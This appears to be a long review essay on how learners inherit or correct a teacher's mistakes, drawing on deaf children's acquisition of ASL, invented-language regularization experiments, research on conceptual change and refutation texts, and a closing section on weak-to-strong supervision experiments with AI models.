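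In either case, children copy more from someone they take to be teaching them. Buchsbaum and colleagues (2011), in *Children's Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, had preschoolers watch an adult perform several sequences of actions on a toy. Only some sequences made the toy play music, and the pattern suggested that some of the actions were unnecessary. Children were more likely to copy a whole sequence when the adult presented herself as a knowledgeable teacher than when she said she didn't know how the toy worked. The Bayesian account predicts this, because an expert's extra step is more likely to have a purpose than a beginner's.

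### How repeated errors can cancel out

Repetition can also make a learner more accurate than the teacher. Suppose a child hears a speaker use version A of a grammatical form in seven sentences and version B in three. The child assumes that only one version is correct, has no initial preference, and thinks the speaker is right at least 60% of the time. Each use of B cancels out one use of A, which leaves four uses of A. At the lowest figure, 60%, each of these multiplies the odds in favour of A by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), so the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1. After 100 sentences in the same proportions, they are 1.5⁴⁰, or about 11 million to 1. If A is correct and the child now always uses it, the child makes no mistakes, despite having learned entirely from someone who makes them 30% of the time.

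This works only if the child assumes there is a single right answer, and if the speaker's mistakes are independent of each other and rarer than the correct form. If B were the correct version, the same reasoning would make the child wrong every time, even though the speaker was wrong only 70% of the time.

### Simon and his parents

Simon is the pseudonym of a deaf boy whose deaf parents had both learned American Sign Language (ASL) after the age of 15 and were his only source of it. According to *Examining Impoverished Input* (Bernath, 2007), his school did not use ASL and none of his classmates had deaf parents. In *When learners surpass their models* (2004), Singleton and Newport tested Simon at age seven on ASL morphemes, the smallest meaningful parts of signs, and compared him with his parents and with eight children who had learned ASL from native signers.

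Simon's parents made the inconsistent mistakes typical of people who learn a language late. *Statistical language learning* (Newport, 2016) reports that they produced the morphemes in verbs of motion correctly about 70–75% of the time, while Simon did so almost 90% of the time. On most morphemes, he did as well as the children of native signers.

Other results show more about what he was doing:

| Feature of ASL | Simon's parents | Simon |
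|---|---|---|
| Morphemes in verbs of motion | Correct about 70–75% of the time | Correct almost 90% of the time |
| Two inflections on the same verb | Mother correct 25% of the time, father never | Correct 100% of the time |
| Handshape for vehicles | Usually one that is not typical of ASL | The same incorrect handshape, used consistently |
| Classifiers, a complex set of morphemes | Inconsistent | More consistent than his parents, but not fully regular |

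The most useful result for understanding inherited errors concerns the handshape for vehicles. *Getting it right by getting it wrong* (Hudson Kam and Newport, 2009) describes how Simon's parents favoured the wrong handshape but did not always use it. Simon used it consistently, so his signing was further from standard ASL than theirs in this respect. This also makes it unlikely that he was learning from a fluent signer, who would have used the right handshape. He seems to have adopted whatever form his parents used most often, which was usually correct but was wrong in this case.

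Mandelshtam and Komarova (2014), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, show that a very simple learning procedure can have this effect. Their learner keeps a score between 0 and L for one version of a form. Each time the learner hears that version, the score goes up by one, and each time it hears the alternative, the score goes down by one, unless it is already at the end of the scale. The learner then uses the version with a probability equal to its score divided by L. If the source uses the version with probability ν, and λ = ν / (1 − ν), the learner's long-run average rate of use is

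P = 1 + (1/L) × [(L + 1) / (λ^(L+1) − 1) − 1 / (λ − 1)]

The formula follows from how often the learner is at each score. In the long run, each score is λ times as common as the one below it, so if the source prefers a version, the learner spends most of its time near the top of the scale. If the source uses a version 70% of the time, a learner with L = 1 also uses it 70% of the time, because it repeats the last thing it heard. With L = 7 the learner uses it about 89% of the time, and with L = 20 about 96%. A longer scale helps because a single odd sentence changes the learner's behaviour less.

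With L = 7 the learner comes close to Simon's score, but that isn't strong evidence for the model, because one can choose L to fit. The model is more useful for showing that a learner can improve on its source without built-in knowledge of grammar. The learner treats right and wrong versions alike, so if the source uses the correct version only 30% of the time, a learner with L = 7 uses it about 11% of the time. Simon's handshape for vehicles follows this pattern.

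This explanation works less well for verbs with two inflections. ASL signers can change a verb's movement to show how many people an action involves or how it unfolds over time, and they can combine the two changes. Simon's parents were reasonably good at making one change, but they usually avoided making two and expressed the meaning less directly. If Simon had adopted their most common solution, he would have done the same. He may instead have learned each inflection separately, from the many verbs that had only one, and then combined them. Bernath goes further and argues that children have access to innate grammatical knowledge that adults lack. Whichever explanation is right, the most common pattern depends on which units the learner counts.

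Simon did not surpass his parents in everything, and he did not always match children who learned from better signers. Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, note that classifiers were an exception, though even children of fluent signers master them late. Inconsistent input may do more lasting damage when the system is complicated, because the learner has fewer clear examples of each part.

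### Inconsistent grammar in the laboratory

With one child, researchers can't vary what the parents do or be certain of everything he saw. Hudson Kam and Newport therefore invented small languages and taught them to adults and children. Most of the grammar was regular, but the determiners, which are short words like "the", were present or absent at random. In the 2005 study, 40 adults spent six sessions of nearly half an hour watching short scenes and hearing sentences that described them. Depending on the group, a determiner followed the noun 45%, 60%, 75% or 100% of the time. When the adults later described new scenes, they did not turn the inconsistency into a rule, but on average used determiners about as often as they had heard them.

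Children behaved differently. The 2009 study included 30 children with an average age of nearly six, and 22 of them heard one of three inconsistent versions of a simplified language. In each version the main determiner followed 60% of the nouns in sentences. The other nouns had no determiner, or had one of two or four rival determiners. Of the 22 children, 19 spoke in a systematic way, compared with 2 of the 12 adults who heard the same languages. (The 2005 paper reports identical counts for two of the four groups of children, so the two studies appear to share 15 children and are not independent confirmation of each other.)

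Many of the systematic children settled on something other than the main form. By Hudson Kam and Newport's counts, 8 of the 22 children always used the main determiner, 8 never used any determiner, one always used a rival determiner, and two made up their own rules, such as using a determiner only in sentences with an object. If the main determiner counts as correct and everything else as a mistake, more of these children settled on a mistake than on the correct form.

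The way the experimenters taught the language may explain many of the missing determiners. Children learned the nouns without determiners before and between the sentences. Counting this vocabulary practice, only 35% of the nouns that learners heard in the version with no rival determiners had a determiner, according to a footnote in the 2005 paper. A child who dropped determiners altogether may therefore have been following the majority pattern across the sentences and vocabulary lessons combined.

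In *Learning a Language from Inconsistent Input*, Austin, Schuler and colleagues (2021) removed this ambiguity by giving every noun in a sentence one of two determiners, *ka* or *po*. In their first inconsistent language, one determiner appeared 67% of the time, and nothing predicted which one a noun would get. Adults also used the more common determiner 67% of the time. Children aged five and six used it 86% of the time, and on the last day 11 of the 15 used it in every answer or all but one.

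To check whether the children had dropped the rarer determiner just because they had not heard it often enough, Austin and colleagues taught another group a language with the same proportions but a fixed pattern, in which four of the six nouns always took one determiner and the other two always took the other. By the last day, these children used the rarer determiner with the right nouns 81% of the time. Children could therefore learn an uncommon form when it appeared in a predictable place, and removed it only when it appeared at random.

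Children can adopt a form even when it appears less than half the time. In another of Austin and colleagues' languages, the most common determiner appeared 40% of the time, a second appeared 20%, and ten others appeared 4% each. Five- and six-year-olds used the most common one 81% of the time. In a different experiment, a determiner also appeared 40% of the time, but the only alternative appeared 60% of the time. Children of the same age used the 40% determiner only about 27% of the time. They were evidently responding to how common a form was compared with the alternatives.

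This may help explain another case that Austin and colleagues describe. Sarah, a deaf girl, learned ASL from her hearing mother, who produced the required morphemes in verbs of motion only about 15% of the time. Her mother's other attempts varied widely. At age ten, Sarah produced consistent ASL morphemes 76% of the time. If her mother's mistakes were all different, the correct form may still have been the one Sarah saw most.

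### Why adults keep the inconsistency

Adults are better than children at most kinds of learning but worse at cleaning up an inconsistent language. One suggestion is that they remember too much. Adults can store a rare form and recall it when they speak, whereas young children, with weaker memories, fall back on the form that comes most easily. Hudson Kam and Newport found some support for this by making the adults' task harder. They kept the main determiner at 60% but increased the number of alternatives. With 16 alternatives, each appearing only 2.5% of the time, adults used the main determiner almost 90% of the time. When the 16 rare determiners each went with a particular noun, a separate group of adults learned them and did not overuse the common ones.

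Later evidence makes the memory explanation less certain. Austin and colleagues expected adults to regularize the language with 12 determiners at least a little, but the adults used the most common one 45% of the time, close to the 40% they had heard. That language had far fewer nouns and verbs than the one with 16 rival determiners, and its most common determiner was less dominant, so it may not have been demanding enough to make adults regularize. Austin and colleagues also note that some attempts to overload adults' memories have made them regularize more, while others have had no effect.

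Some children also seem to have recognised the rarer forms as acceptable but still not used them. If so, their speech was more regular than their knowledge. After learning a language with a 60–40 split, five- and six-year-olds rated sentences with the less common determiner nearly as highly as those with the more common one, and higher than sentences with a determiner they had never heard. But the children in the 2005 study rated sentences without a determiner, which they had heard often, no higher than sentences with a determiner in the wrong place. Young children find such ratings difficult, so neither result is very firm.

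The change appears by age seven or eight. In the experiment with the 60–40 split, children of that age used the main determiner 60% of the time, matching what they had heard, while younger children used it 73% of the time. The groups were small, and the difference between the younger children and adults fell just short of statistical significance in one analysis. The gap between the older and younger children was much wider in the language with 12 determiners, where the older children used the main determiner 49% of the time and the younger children 81%.

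Learners who reproduce the inconsistency are right less often than they would be if they always chose the most common option. Psychologists have long asked people to predict which of two lights will flash next. If one light flashes 70% of the time at random, the best strategy is to choose it every time and be right 70% of the time. Most adults instead choose it about 70% of the time, which makes them right on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the trials. Hudson Kam and Newport point out that young children are less likely to match the proportions this way. The adults get worse results even though they have learned the proportions more accurately.

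Adults may have a good reason to copy a teacher's inconsistent determiners in a language lesson. In real languages, different forms usually mean different things or suit different situations. Adults who think the teacher is competent may therefore assume that the teacher has a reason for choosing between two determiners, and try to learn the variation. They might regularize more if they knew that the teacher was a beginner who made mistakes, but none of these experiments tested that.

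### Do learners repair scattered errors and keep consistent ones?

There is good evidence that learners inherit systematic errors, but less that they repair random ones. Both adults and children learned forms that appeared rarely but predictably. If a parent always made the same mistake with the same few words, a child would presumably learn it. A student would presumably also learn a wrong answer that a teacher gives every time because of a misconception.

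Only some learners remove random variation, and only under some conditions. Most adults reproduced it, and so did most seven- and eight-year-olds. The younger children who removed it made their speech more uniform, but they weren't correcting mistakes as such, because learners of an invented language can't tell which form is the mistake. Making speech more uniform makes a learner more accurate if the most common form is correct, and less accurate if it isn't. A mistake can also survive without being perfectly consistent. Simon's parents favoured the wrong handshape for vehicles but didn't always use it, and he used it more consistently than they did.

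Young children tend to adopt the most common form in each context they can distinguish, and random errors disappear when correct forms outnumber them. This conclusion relies heavily on small experiments with invented languages and on a handful of deaf children. Simon is the best documented of these children, but he is one child with one pair of parents. Hudson Kam and Newport mention three others, with hearing parents, whose signing also became more regular than the signing they had seen.

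The correct form in a language depends largely on what its speakers do, so a child who follows the majority will usually be right. Scientific facts don't depend on what people believe, so if most of the people a pupil knows think that summer comes when the Earth is nearer the Sun, the pupil will be wrong to agree with them. But pupils can check the consequences of scientific beliefs. Anyone can squeeze a lamp's cord and see whether the light dims, whereas Simon could not have done an experiment to find out which handshape was right.

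Pupils also come to science lessons with existing ideas, whereas the children in the laboratory had no opinion about *ka* and *po*. A teacher's occasional slip of the tongue probably does little harm in either subject, because the pupil soon hears the correct version more often. But a teacher who holds a misconception will state it the same way each time, so a pupil who hears about the topic from nobody else won't hear a majority of correct statements. To reject the misconception, the pupil would need some other reason to doubt it, such as an observation, a textbook or a strong prior belief.

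## Why do misconceptions persist, and what corrects them?

Pupils often keep a misconception even when they have good reason to doubt it. They may hear the correct account, repeat it on a test and return to the old idea a month later. Psychologists disagree about why, and their explanations lead to different advice for teachers.

### Four accounts of what goes wrong

In 1982 Posner and colleagues compared learners who hold a misconception to scientists with a failing theory. *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change* (Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak, 2019) summarises their account. The learner must first become dissatisfied with the old idea, and the replacement must then be intelligible, plausible and fruitful, meaning that it helps to explain things. For example, a pupil might think that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the Sun. A teacher might create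 dissatisfaction by pointing out that Australia has summer while Europe has winter, although both are about the same distance from the Sun. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains this, and also why summer days are longer. But a pupil who can't picture the tilt will find the new account unintelligible, and will probably keep the old one despite its problems.

Vosniadou puts more weight on the beliefs surrounding a misconception. *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* (Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou, 2025) describes her theory that children arrive at school with a fairly coherent set of beliefs drawn from everyday experience and can't easily change one without changing others. Young children see that the ground is flat and that unsupported things fall. When adults tell them that the Earth is round, many interpret the new fact to fit these beliefs.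 In a 1992 study, Vosniadou and Brewer interviewed 60 American schoolchildren. Some described the Earth as a hollow ball with people living on flat ground inside it. Others believed in two Earths, a round one in the sky and a flat one under their feet. These children had combined a correct lesson with what they already believed, forming a new misconception that no adult had taught them.

Chi argues that the most stubborn errors come from putting a concept in the wrong category. Pupils who expect a lamp to dim when someone squeezes its cord are treating electricity as a substance that flows like water, when a current is better understood as a process. Learning more facts about the substance won't help them. Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues (2024), in *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions*, use whales to show how revising a concept differs from adding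 a fact, such as that whales have horizontal tail fins. A learner who reclassifies whales from fish to mammals has revised a concept, and can now work out other things, including that whales breathe air.

diSessa doubts that there is usually a theory to overturn. He thinks that intuitive knowledge consists of many small, loosely connected pieces, each of which is right in some situations. "Closer means stronger" is true of fires and loudspeakers, and a pupil who has to explain summer on the spot may reach for it. On this view, the pupil doesn't need to reject the idea, only to learn where it applies.

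| Account | Source of the error | Expected answers to related questions | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posner | An inadequate theory | Consistent with the theory | Evidence the theory can't explain, and a better theory |
| Vosniadou | A set of linked everyday beliefs | Mostly consistent, sometimes a blend of old and new | Slow revision of several beliefs |
| Chi | A concept in the wrong category | All treat the concept as the same wrong kind of thing | Teaching the right category |
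| diSessa | A useful idea applied in the wrong place | Vary with the wording and the situation | Practice in judging where each idea applies |

### Do the wrong answers fit together?

The accounts conflict most clearly over how consistent a pupil's answers should be. If the pupil has a theory, the answers to different questions about the Earth should all follow from it, whereas if the pupil has only unconnected pieces of knowledge, the answers should change depending on which piece a question brings to mind.

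Vosniadou and Brewer could match each of 49 children, out of 60, to a single consistent picture of the Earth, which supports the view that children hold a theory of it. But the study relied on drawings and open questions, and the children may have misunderstood what the interviewer wanted. When Nobes and Panagiotaki later gave similar tasks to adults, many also gave answers that would have counted as naive, apparently because they found the questions ambiguous. There is a similar dispute about force. Vosniadou and a colleague found that children's ideas about it were largely consistent, but diSessa and colleagues repeated much of the study and found that the ideas were not.

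Inconsistent answers don't settle the matter either, because Vosniadou also expects learners to hold conflicting beliefs while they are changing their minds. Skopeliti and colleagues surveyed 160 trainee teachers in Greece about learning and teaching. Many agreed both that learners construct their own understanding and that the main goal of teaching is to increase the amount of knowledge in pupils' memories. Skopeliti and colleagues interpret this as a belief system partway through a change, but it could equally be a collection of separate ideas that the trainees had never compared. The two beliefs may not contradict each other at all, since a teacher can reasonably want pupils both to understand things for themselves and to remember more.

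Some misconceptions may be coherent and others not. A child sees the ground and the sky every day and has years to form a stable picture of them, but may never have thought about the cause of summer until a teacher asks.

### Old ideas survive beside new ones

The word "replacement" implies that the old idea goes away once a learner accepts the new one. Shtulman and Valcarcel tested this in a conference paper, *Ghosts of Theories Past* (2011), and in a *Cognition* article the following year. They asked college-educated adults to judge as fast as possible whether statements were true. Some statements were both scientifically and intuitively true, such as that the Moon revolves around the Earth. Others had the same form but went against intuition, such as that the Earth revolves around the Sun.

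The adults were slower and less accurate on the counterintuitive statements, across ten subjects that ranged from astronomy and mechanics to genetics and fractions. Doing worse on both measures suggests that something was interfering with the right answer. If they had been slower but more accurate, they might just have been taking more care. Under time pressure, many even denied that the Earth orbits the Sun, though they presumably knew that it does.

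Children learning science have to contend with intuitions such as the idea that animals are alive but plants are not (Young and Shtulman, 2020, *How Children's Cognitive Reflection Shapes Their Science Understanding*). Adults sometimes make the same mistake when they have to answer quickly.

Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded in a 2012 article that scientific knowledge "serves to mask, rather than replace, one's initial intuitions" (quoted in Occidental College's *science fact or fiction*). Brain imaging gives this some support. *Priming Counterintuitive Scientific Ideas* cites studies in which people reasoning about counterintuitive science showed more activity in brain areas involved in inhibiting a response. This would make sense if they were holding back an intuitive answer, but the evidence is indirect because the same areas are active in many other tasks.

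Another possible explanation for the slower answers is that the adults formed the wrong answer afresh rather than recalling a stored childhood theory. The Sun still appears to cross the sky every day, so the wrong answer could come to mind each time they are asked. This explanation is less convincing for genetics or fractions, because we learn less about them from everyday experience. Under either explanation, the learner has to override a wrong answer that still comes to mind quickly after science lessons.

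This makes Posner's account look incomplete, because a pupil can be dissatisfied with an old idea, accept a better one, and still have both. This fits better with diSessa's view that learners keep their intuitive ideas and get better at choosing between them. Keeping both can even be useful. An astronomer deciding when to close the curtains can sensibly think of the Sun as going down.

If the old idea survives, a correction succeeds when the new idea comes to mind more readily than the old one, and it can fail later even if the learner picks up no new misconceptions. A test given right after a lesson would tend to overstate the benefit, because the correct idea is freshest then.

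### How a refutation text works

A refutation text tries to give the correct account an advantage by presenting it together with the misconception. Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, give an example about blood, which in slightly shortened form goes like this:

1. Many people think that blood slows down where a vessel narrows, just as cars slow down where a road narrows.
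2. This is false, because blood is a liquid and can't be compressed.
3. Blood actually speeds up, because the same volume has to get through a smaller opening in the same time.

The third step follows from a simple equation. The volume passing any point each second is the area of the vessel's cross-section times the speed of the blood:

flow = area × speed

The flow has to be the same all the way along, or blood would pile up somewhere. So if the area halves, the speed must double.

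A textbook might give only the third step. A reader who thinks of blood as traffic could understand every word of it without noticing that it contradicts what they believe. The first step brings the old belief to mind, and the second makes the conflict obvious. According to the Knowledge Revision Components framework, a theory Danielson and colleagues describe, the text works because the reader has both ideas in working memory at once and can compare them. The next time the subject comes up, the two ideas will compete, and the correct one is more likely to win if the reader has a good explanation for it. The theory assumes that information stays in long-term memory once it is there, so it predicts that the misconception will remain.

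Yazbec and colleagues describe experiments with stories that suggest why the explanation matters. Readers learned that a character called Mary was a strict vegetarian, and later that she had ordered a cheeseburger. If the story said only that Mary had recently started eating meat, the old information still disrupted their reading. The disruption was smaller if the story gave a reason, such as a doctor telling her to eat meat because she was short of vitamins. Similarly, telling a pupil that an idea is wrong may do little if the pupil has nothing to put in its place.

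The writer of a refutation text has to know which mistake readers are likely to make, and many of the science teachers in Sadler's study couldn't predict this. The writer also has to repeat the mistake, perhaps to some readers who have never heard it. Psychologists used to worry that readers would remember the claim and forget that it was false, but Danielson and colleagues found no sign that corrections commonly backfire in people. The same worry arises when developers train models on texts marked as false.

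### Do refutation texts beat ordinary explanations?

Danielson and colleagues combined 76 studies with a total of 10,265 participants. All of the studies compared a refutation text with an ordinary text about the same subject, so the results show what the refutation adds to an explanation. They measured the difference with Hedges' g, which is roughly

g = (average score after refutation text − average score after ordinary text) / standard deviation

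For accurate beliefs, g was 0.37 for scores after reading and 0.36 for changes from before to after. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text did better than about 64% of those who read an ordinary text. Readers of refutation texts also held fewer inaccurate beliefs, by a similar margin. Attitudes and emotions did not differ significantly, though only seven studies measured each.

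The effect varies a lot around that average. For accurate beliefs after reading, Danielson and colleagues calculated a 95% prediction interval (the range in which a new study's effect would probably fall) of −0.53 to 1.26. A new refutation text could therefore be very effective, or do worse than an ordinary one. They tried to explain the variation with 26 features of the studies, including the subject, the readers' level of education and the style of the text, but none made a significant difference. They take this as a sign that refutation texts work almost everywhere, but it seems more accurate to say that the texts help on average and that nobody can yet predict when they won't.

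Versteeg and colleagues ran one of the experiments in which refutation made no difference. They gave 161 first-year medical undergraduates in Leiden four questions about blood flow and pressure, then a text about each question, then four similar questions. Half read ordinary explanations of the correct answers, and the rest read the same explanations with the misconception and its refutation added.

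| | Correct before | Correct after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refutation texts | 36.3% | 58.8% | 22.5 points |
| Ordinary texts | 34.3% | 57.1% | 22.8 points |

Both groups learned a good deal, but the refutation group did not learn measurably more. Judging from the spread of scores, the average effect in the meta-analysis would have put that group roughly ten points ahead. With only four questions and about 80 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an advantage of two or three points.

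The questions may have helped the readers of ordinary texts. Participants had to choose an explanation for each answer, and the wrong explanations were based on likely misconceptions, so everyone had just been thinking about those misconceptions. The first step of a refutation text is supposed to achieve the same thing. This probably isn't the whole explanation, though. Danielson and colleagues cite an experiment designed to check for this effect, in which taking a test beforehand helped, but refutation texts still worked better than ordinary ones.

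Yazbec and colleagues also found no overall advantage. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. Each of the 157 undergraduates read both kinds of text and so served as their own comparison. The kind of text affected how much they improved only in combination with their views about the nature of knowledge, such as how changeable they thought it was.

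Versteeg and colleagues' most informative result is that people were less likely to correct a wrong answer if they had been confident in it. The researchers had asked participants how sure they were of each answer, and expected the reverse, because being wrong would surprise confident people more. Participants who read refutation texts corrected 61% of the wrong answers they had been unsure about, but only 36% of those they had been confident about. For those who read ordinary texts, the figures were 66% and 40%. Many of the unsure answers were probably guesses by people who had no firm belief and only needed to learn the right answer. An average across all wrong answers therefore makes misconceptions look easier to correct than they are.

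Even a successful correction may not produce conceptual change. Danielson and colleagues point out that a reader can stop believing that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility without understanding anything new about viruses or fertility. Correcting a mistake about the greenhouse effect is more likely to change how the reader thinks about global warming as a whole, because the rest of the subject depends on that effect. Changing more deeply rooted ideas, such as what science is, probably takes longer teaching than one text can provide.

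### What is left after a month

Teachers have misconceptions about teaching as well as about their subjects. A popular one is that teachers should adapt their lessons to each pupil's "learning style", which good evidence contradicts. In *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020) tried to correct nine such beliefs in 64 trainee teachers in the Basque Country. Each trainee read refutation texts about six of the beliefs and nothing about the other three. For three of the six, the text also explained where the belief came from and why that source wasn't credible.

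The trainees rated how strongly they believed each idea six or seven weeks before reading, immediately after reading, and again 30 days later. Right after reading, they believed the refuted ideas less than the others. A month later, their belief in the refuted ideas had returned to about its original level, although it was still lower than their belief in the ideas they had read nothing about. Discrediting the source made no difference to their beliefs at any stage.

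The trainees also rated how likely they were to use or recommend teaching methods based on the misconceptions. Ratings for a misconception fell after the reading session and then rose, whether or not the trainee had read a text about that misconception. There was no good evidence that the refutation had changed what trainees intended to do.

Ferrero and colleagues had used the same method in an earlier experiment with practising teachers. Refutation texts again reduced belief in the misconceptions at first, but all the effects had disappeared a month later. The teachers' intention to use methods based on the misconceptions never changed.

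Other corrections have lasted longer. Ferrero and colleagues cite a study of trainee teachers in which a refutation text about projectile motion still had an effect after two months, though the researchers had combined the text with a real demonstration. Danielson and colleagues cite one study in which the benefit lasted six months and another, about autism myths, in which it faded. Across the studies in their meta-analysis, the advantage of refutation texts didn't shrink significantly as the delay before the test grew.

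This last result is less reassuring than it sounds. It comes from comparing studies with different delays, not from following the same people over time. It also concerns the gap between readers of two kinds of text. If both groups forget at the same rate, that gap can stay the same while the misconception returns in both.

The trainees in the Basque Country may also have relapsed because other people kept repeating the misconceptions. Ferrero and colleagues asked what they had heard about each one since the experiment began. In 35% of cases, the trainees had heard information that agreed with the refutation text, and in 26% they had heard information that contradicted it. Those who had heard more information supporting the text believed the misconceptions less, though this is only a correlation. Physics lessons are contradicted less often in this way, since few people make claims about projectiles.

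### When belief changes and behaviour doesn't

People also have misconceptions about self-regulated learning, which means planning one's own learning, checking progress, and changing approach when necessary. One is that good learners understand things immediately or not at all. Two recent studies in this area help show how much changing a belief achieves.

Skopeliti and colleagues had their 160 trainee teachers read one of four texts that recommended self-regulated learning. One was a plain explanation. The others added criticism of traditional teaching, an analogy, or both. The analogy compared a pupil who manages their own learning to a tourist exploring a new place alone. The version with both additions also compared a traditional pupil to a tourist who follows a guide.

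All four texts made trainees less inclined to see teaching as the transmission of information. On a six-point scale where higher scores mean rejecting that view, readers of the text with both additions rose from 3.21 to 4.10, while readers of the other texts gained less than 0.65. Readers of the text with both additions were also the least likely to hold conflicting beliefs afterwards. But that text was the longest, at 1,080 words compared with 512 for the plain explanation, and the researchers tested the change within each group but did not directly test the differences between texts. The trainees also answered the questions immediately after reading, when they could easily tell which view they were meant to adopt.

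Skopeliti and colleagues cite earlier research in which trainee teachers praised self-regulated learning in questionnaires but then gave their pupils little or no explicit instruction in it. Skopeliti and colleagues did not measure how the trainees in their own study taught.

In *Misconceptions and Lack of Knowledge of Self-Regulation of Learning Hinder Students' Use*, Fischer and Dignath (2026) did look at behaviour. They had 109 German undergraduates watch a ten-minute video that showed someone working on a university assignment, demonstrated good strategies and refuted common misconceptions. Another 48 watched an unrelated video. Both before and after the video, each student had 40 minutes to prepare for a conversation with a child's parents, using material that was only partly relevant. Every ten minutes the students wrote down what they had been doing and thinking, and the researchers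 counted the learning strategies they mentioned.

| Average score | Video | Before | Right after | Four weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions (1–6) | Refuting | 2.26 | 2.16 | 2.40 |
| | Unrelated | 2.19 | 2.22 | 2.47 |
| Knowledge of strategies (0–9) | Refuting | 1.92 | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| | Unrelated | 1.69 | 1.67 | 1.44 |
| Strategies used in the task | Refuting | 15.8 | 14.4 | – |
| | Unrelated | 15.3 | 13.9 | – |
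| Quality of the work (0–20) | Refuting | 7.93 | 8.66 | – |
| | Unrelated | 8.48 | 8.49 | – |

The refuting video increased knowledge and slightly reduced misconceptions. It had no significant effect on the number of strategies people used or on the quality of their work. Fischer and Dignath found no significant change over the following four weeks, but the averages suggest that most of the gain in knowledge had gone by then. (About a tenth of the participants had dropped out, so the last column describes a slightly different group.)

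It would be a mistake to conclude that beliefs have no influence on behaviour. Before the videos, people with more misconceptions used fewer strategies. A person one standard deviation higher on misconceptions was about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on strategies, after allowing for knowledge and confidence. Suppose that misconceptions really caused this difference. The video reduced misconceptions by 0.10 points, about a sixth of a standard deviation, so it should have raised the use of strategies by only

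1/6 × 1/4 ≈ 0.04 standard deviations

An experiment with 157 people has almost no chance of detecting such a small effect. Participants also had no time to practise, because they did little more than fill in some questionnaires between the video and the second task. The experiment therefore shows that a short video didn't change behaviour on the same day, but not what a larger change in belief would do over a term.

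Habits and circumstances also affect what people do. A trainee who stops believing in learning styles still has to plan lessons, perhaps in a school where everyone else uses learning styles. Ferrero and colleagues' texts gave trainees a reason to doubt the old methods, but one reading session could hardly teach them to use new ones well.

### Are errors from a teacher harder to correct?

None of these experiments sorted misconceptions by where they came from, so they can't show directly whether an error learned from a teacher is harder to correct than one from everyday experience. There are plausible arguments on both sides.

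The Bayesian calculation in the previous section suggests that taught errors should be easier to correct than misconceptions from everyday experience. In that example, a trusted teacher raised a pupil's confidence in a false rule from 30% to 79%, multiplying the odds by nine. If an equally trusted and independent source then says the rule is false, the odds fall by the same factor and the pupil's confidence returns to 30%. But a pupil who is 95% sure of a misconception after years of everyday experience has odds of 19 to 1. The same correction reduces these to about 2 to 1, leaving the pupil 68% confident. Everyday experience also keeps supplying apparent evidence after the correction, as when the Sun seems to move across the sky, whereas a pupil may never hear the mistaken teacher again.

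The calculation assumes that the pupil can fully discount what the teacher said, and human memory may not work like that. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) describes what researchers call "conceptual contamination", in which incorrect information already learned interferes with learning the correct information. In the same article, Danielson says that people absorb correct ideas and misconceptions alike. Pupils are also likely to be confident in a mistake if their teacher has repeated it for a year, set homework on it and marked it right. Versteeg and colleagues found that people correct their confident mistakes less often. If the pupils have used the idea to make sense of later lessons, as they might with the rule that atoms need eight outer electrons, they would have to revise their understanding of those lessons too.

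Misconceptions about education offer weak evidence that errors from other people may be harder to remove than errors from experience. Trainees pick up many of these misconceptions from courses, colleagues and books, and the corrections in Ferrero and colleagues' experiments faded within a month, while the correction about projectiles lasted for two. But the experiments differed in many other ways, and misconceptions about education don't come only from other people. Asberger, Thomm and Bauer (2021), in *On predictors of misconceptions about educational topics*, note that everyone forms beliefs about education from their own schooling, and that these beliefs are closely tied to personal values. In their survey of 315 German undergraduates, those who valued conventional goals such as discipline were more likely to believe, wrongly, that making weak pupils repeat a year is effective. Other misconceptions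 had different predictors, so people may hold on to misconceptions for different reasons even within this one subject.

Ferrero and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that just telling pupils their teacher taught them something wrong would help much, since refuting a misconception and discrediting its source worked no better than refuting it alone. However, their texts discredited sources that the trainees may never have met, and pupils might react differently to news about a teacher they know.

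Researchers could test the question more directly by using a misleading video like Kulgemeyer and Wittwer's to teach a misconception to pupils who don't yet hold it. They could then give the same refutation text to these pupils and to others who already hold the misconception from everyday experience, and test both groups again after a month. The groups would need to be equally confident in the misconception before reading the text. Otherwise, any difference between them might only reflect that confident mistakes are harder to correct.

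## When do strong models copy a weak supervisor's mistakes?

Experiments on models avoid some of the problems that make classroom studies hard to interpret. Researchers have every label the supervisor gave, so they can see which wrong answers the student repeats. They can also swap the supervisor's mistakes for an equal number of different ones and train the student again. Strong students usually copy some mistakes and correct others. The share they copy often depends less on how many mistakes the supervisor makes than on whether those mistakes follow a pattern and what the student already knows.

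### The 2023 experiment

Burns and colleagues published their weak-to-strong experiment in December 2023. Its scores are dated, since the largest student was GPT-4, but later studies still use its design. The researchers took pretrained models from the GPT-4 family. The largest had taken roughly ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They gave the models three kinds of task: yes/no questions from 22 language datasets, on subjects such as ethics and common sense; chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move; and reward modelling, which means predicting which chatbot answer people will prefer. Developers use these predictions as rewards when they train chatbots.

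With plain finetuning on weak labels, how far the students beat their supervisors depended on the task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) |
|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when student and supervisor were close in size |
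| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% |

Larger students recovered more of the gap on language questions but less of it on chess. Burns and colleagues list the poor result on reward modelling as an open question. It is the most worrying of the three results because reward modelling is the closest to how developers use human ratings. But human ratings were the ground truth in this task, so the result shows how well a student recovers from a small model's mistakes about people's preferences, not from people's own rating mistakes.

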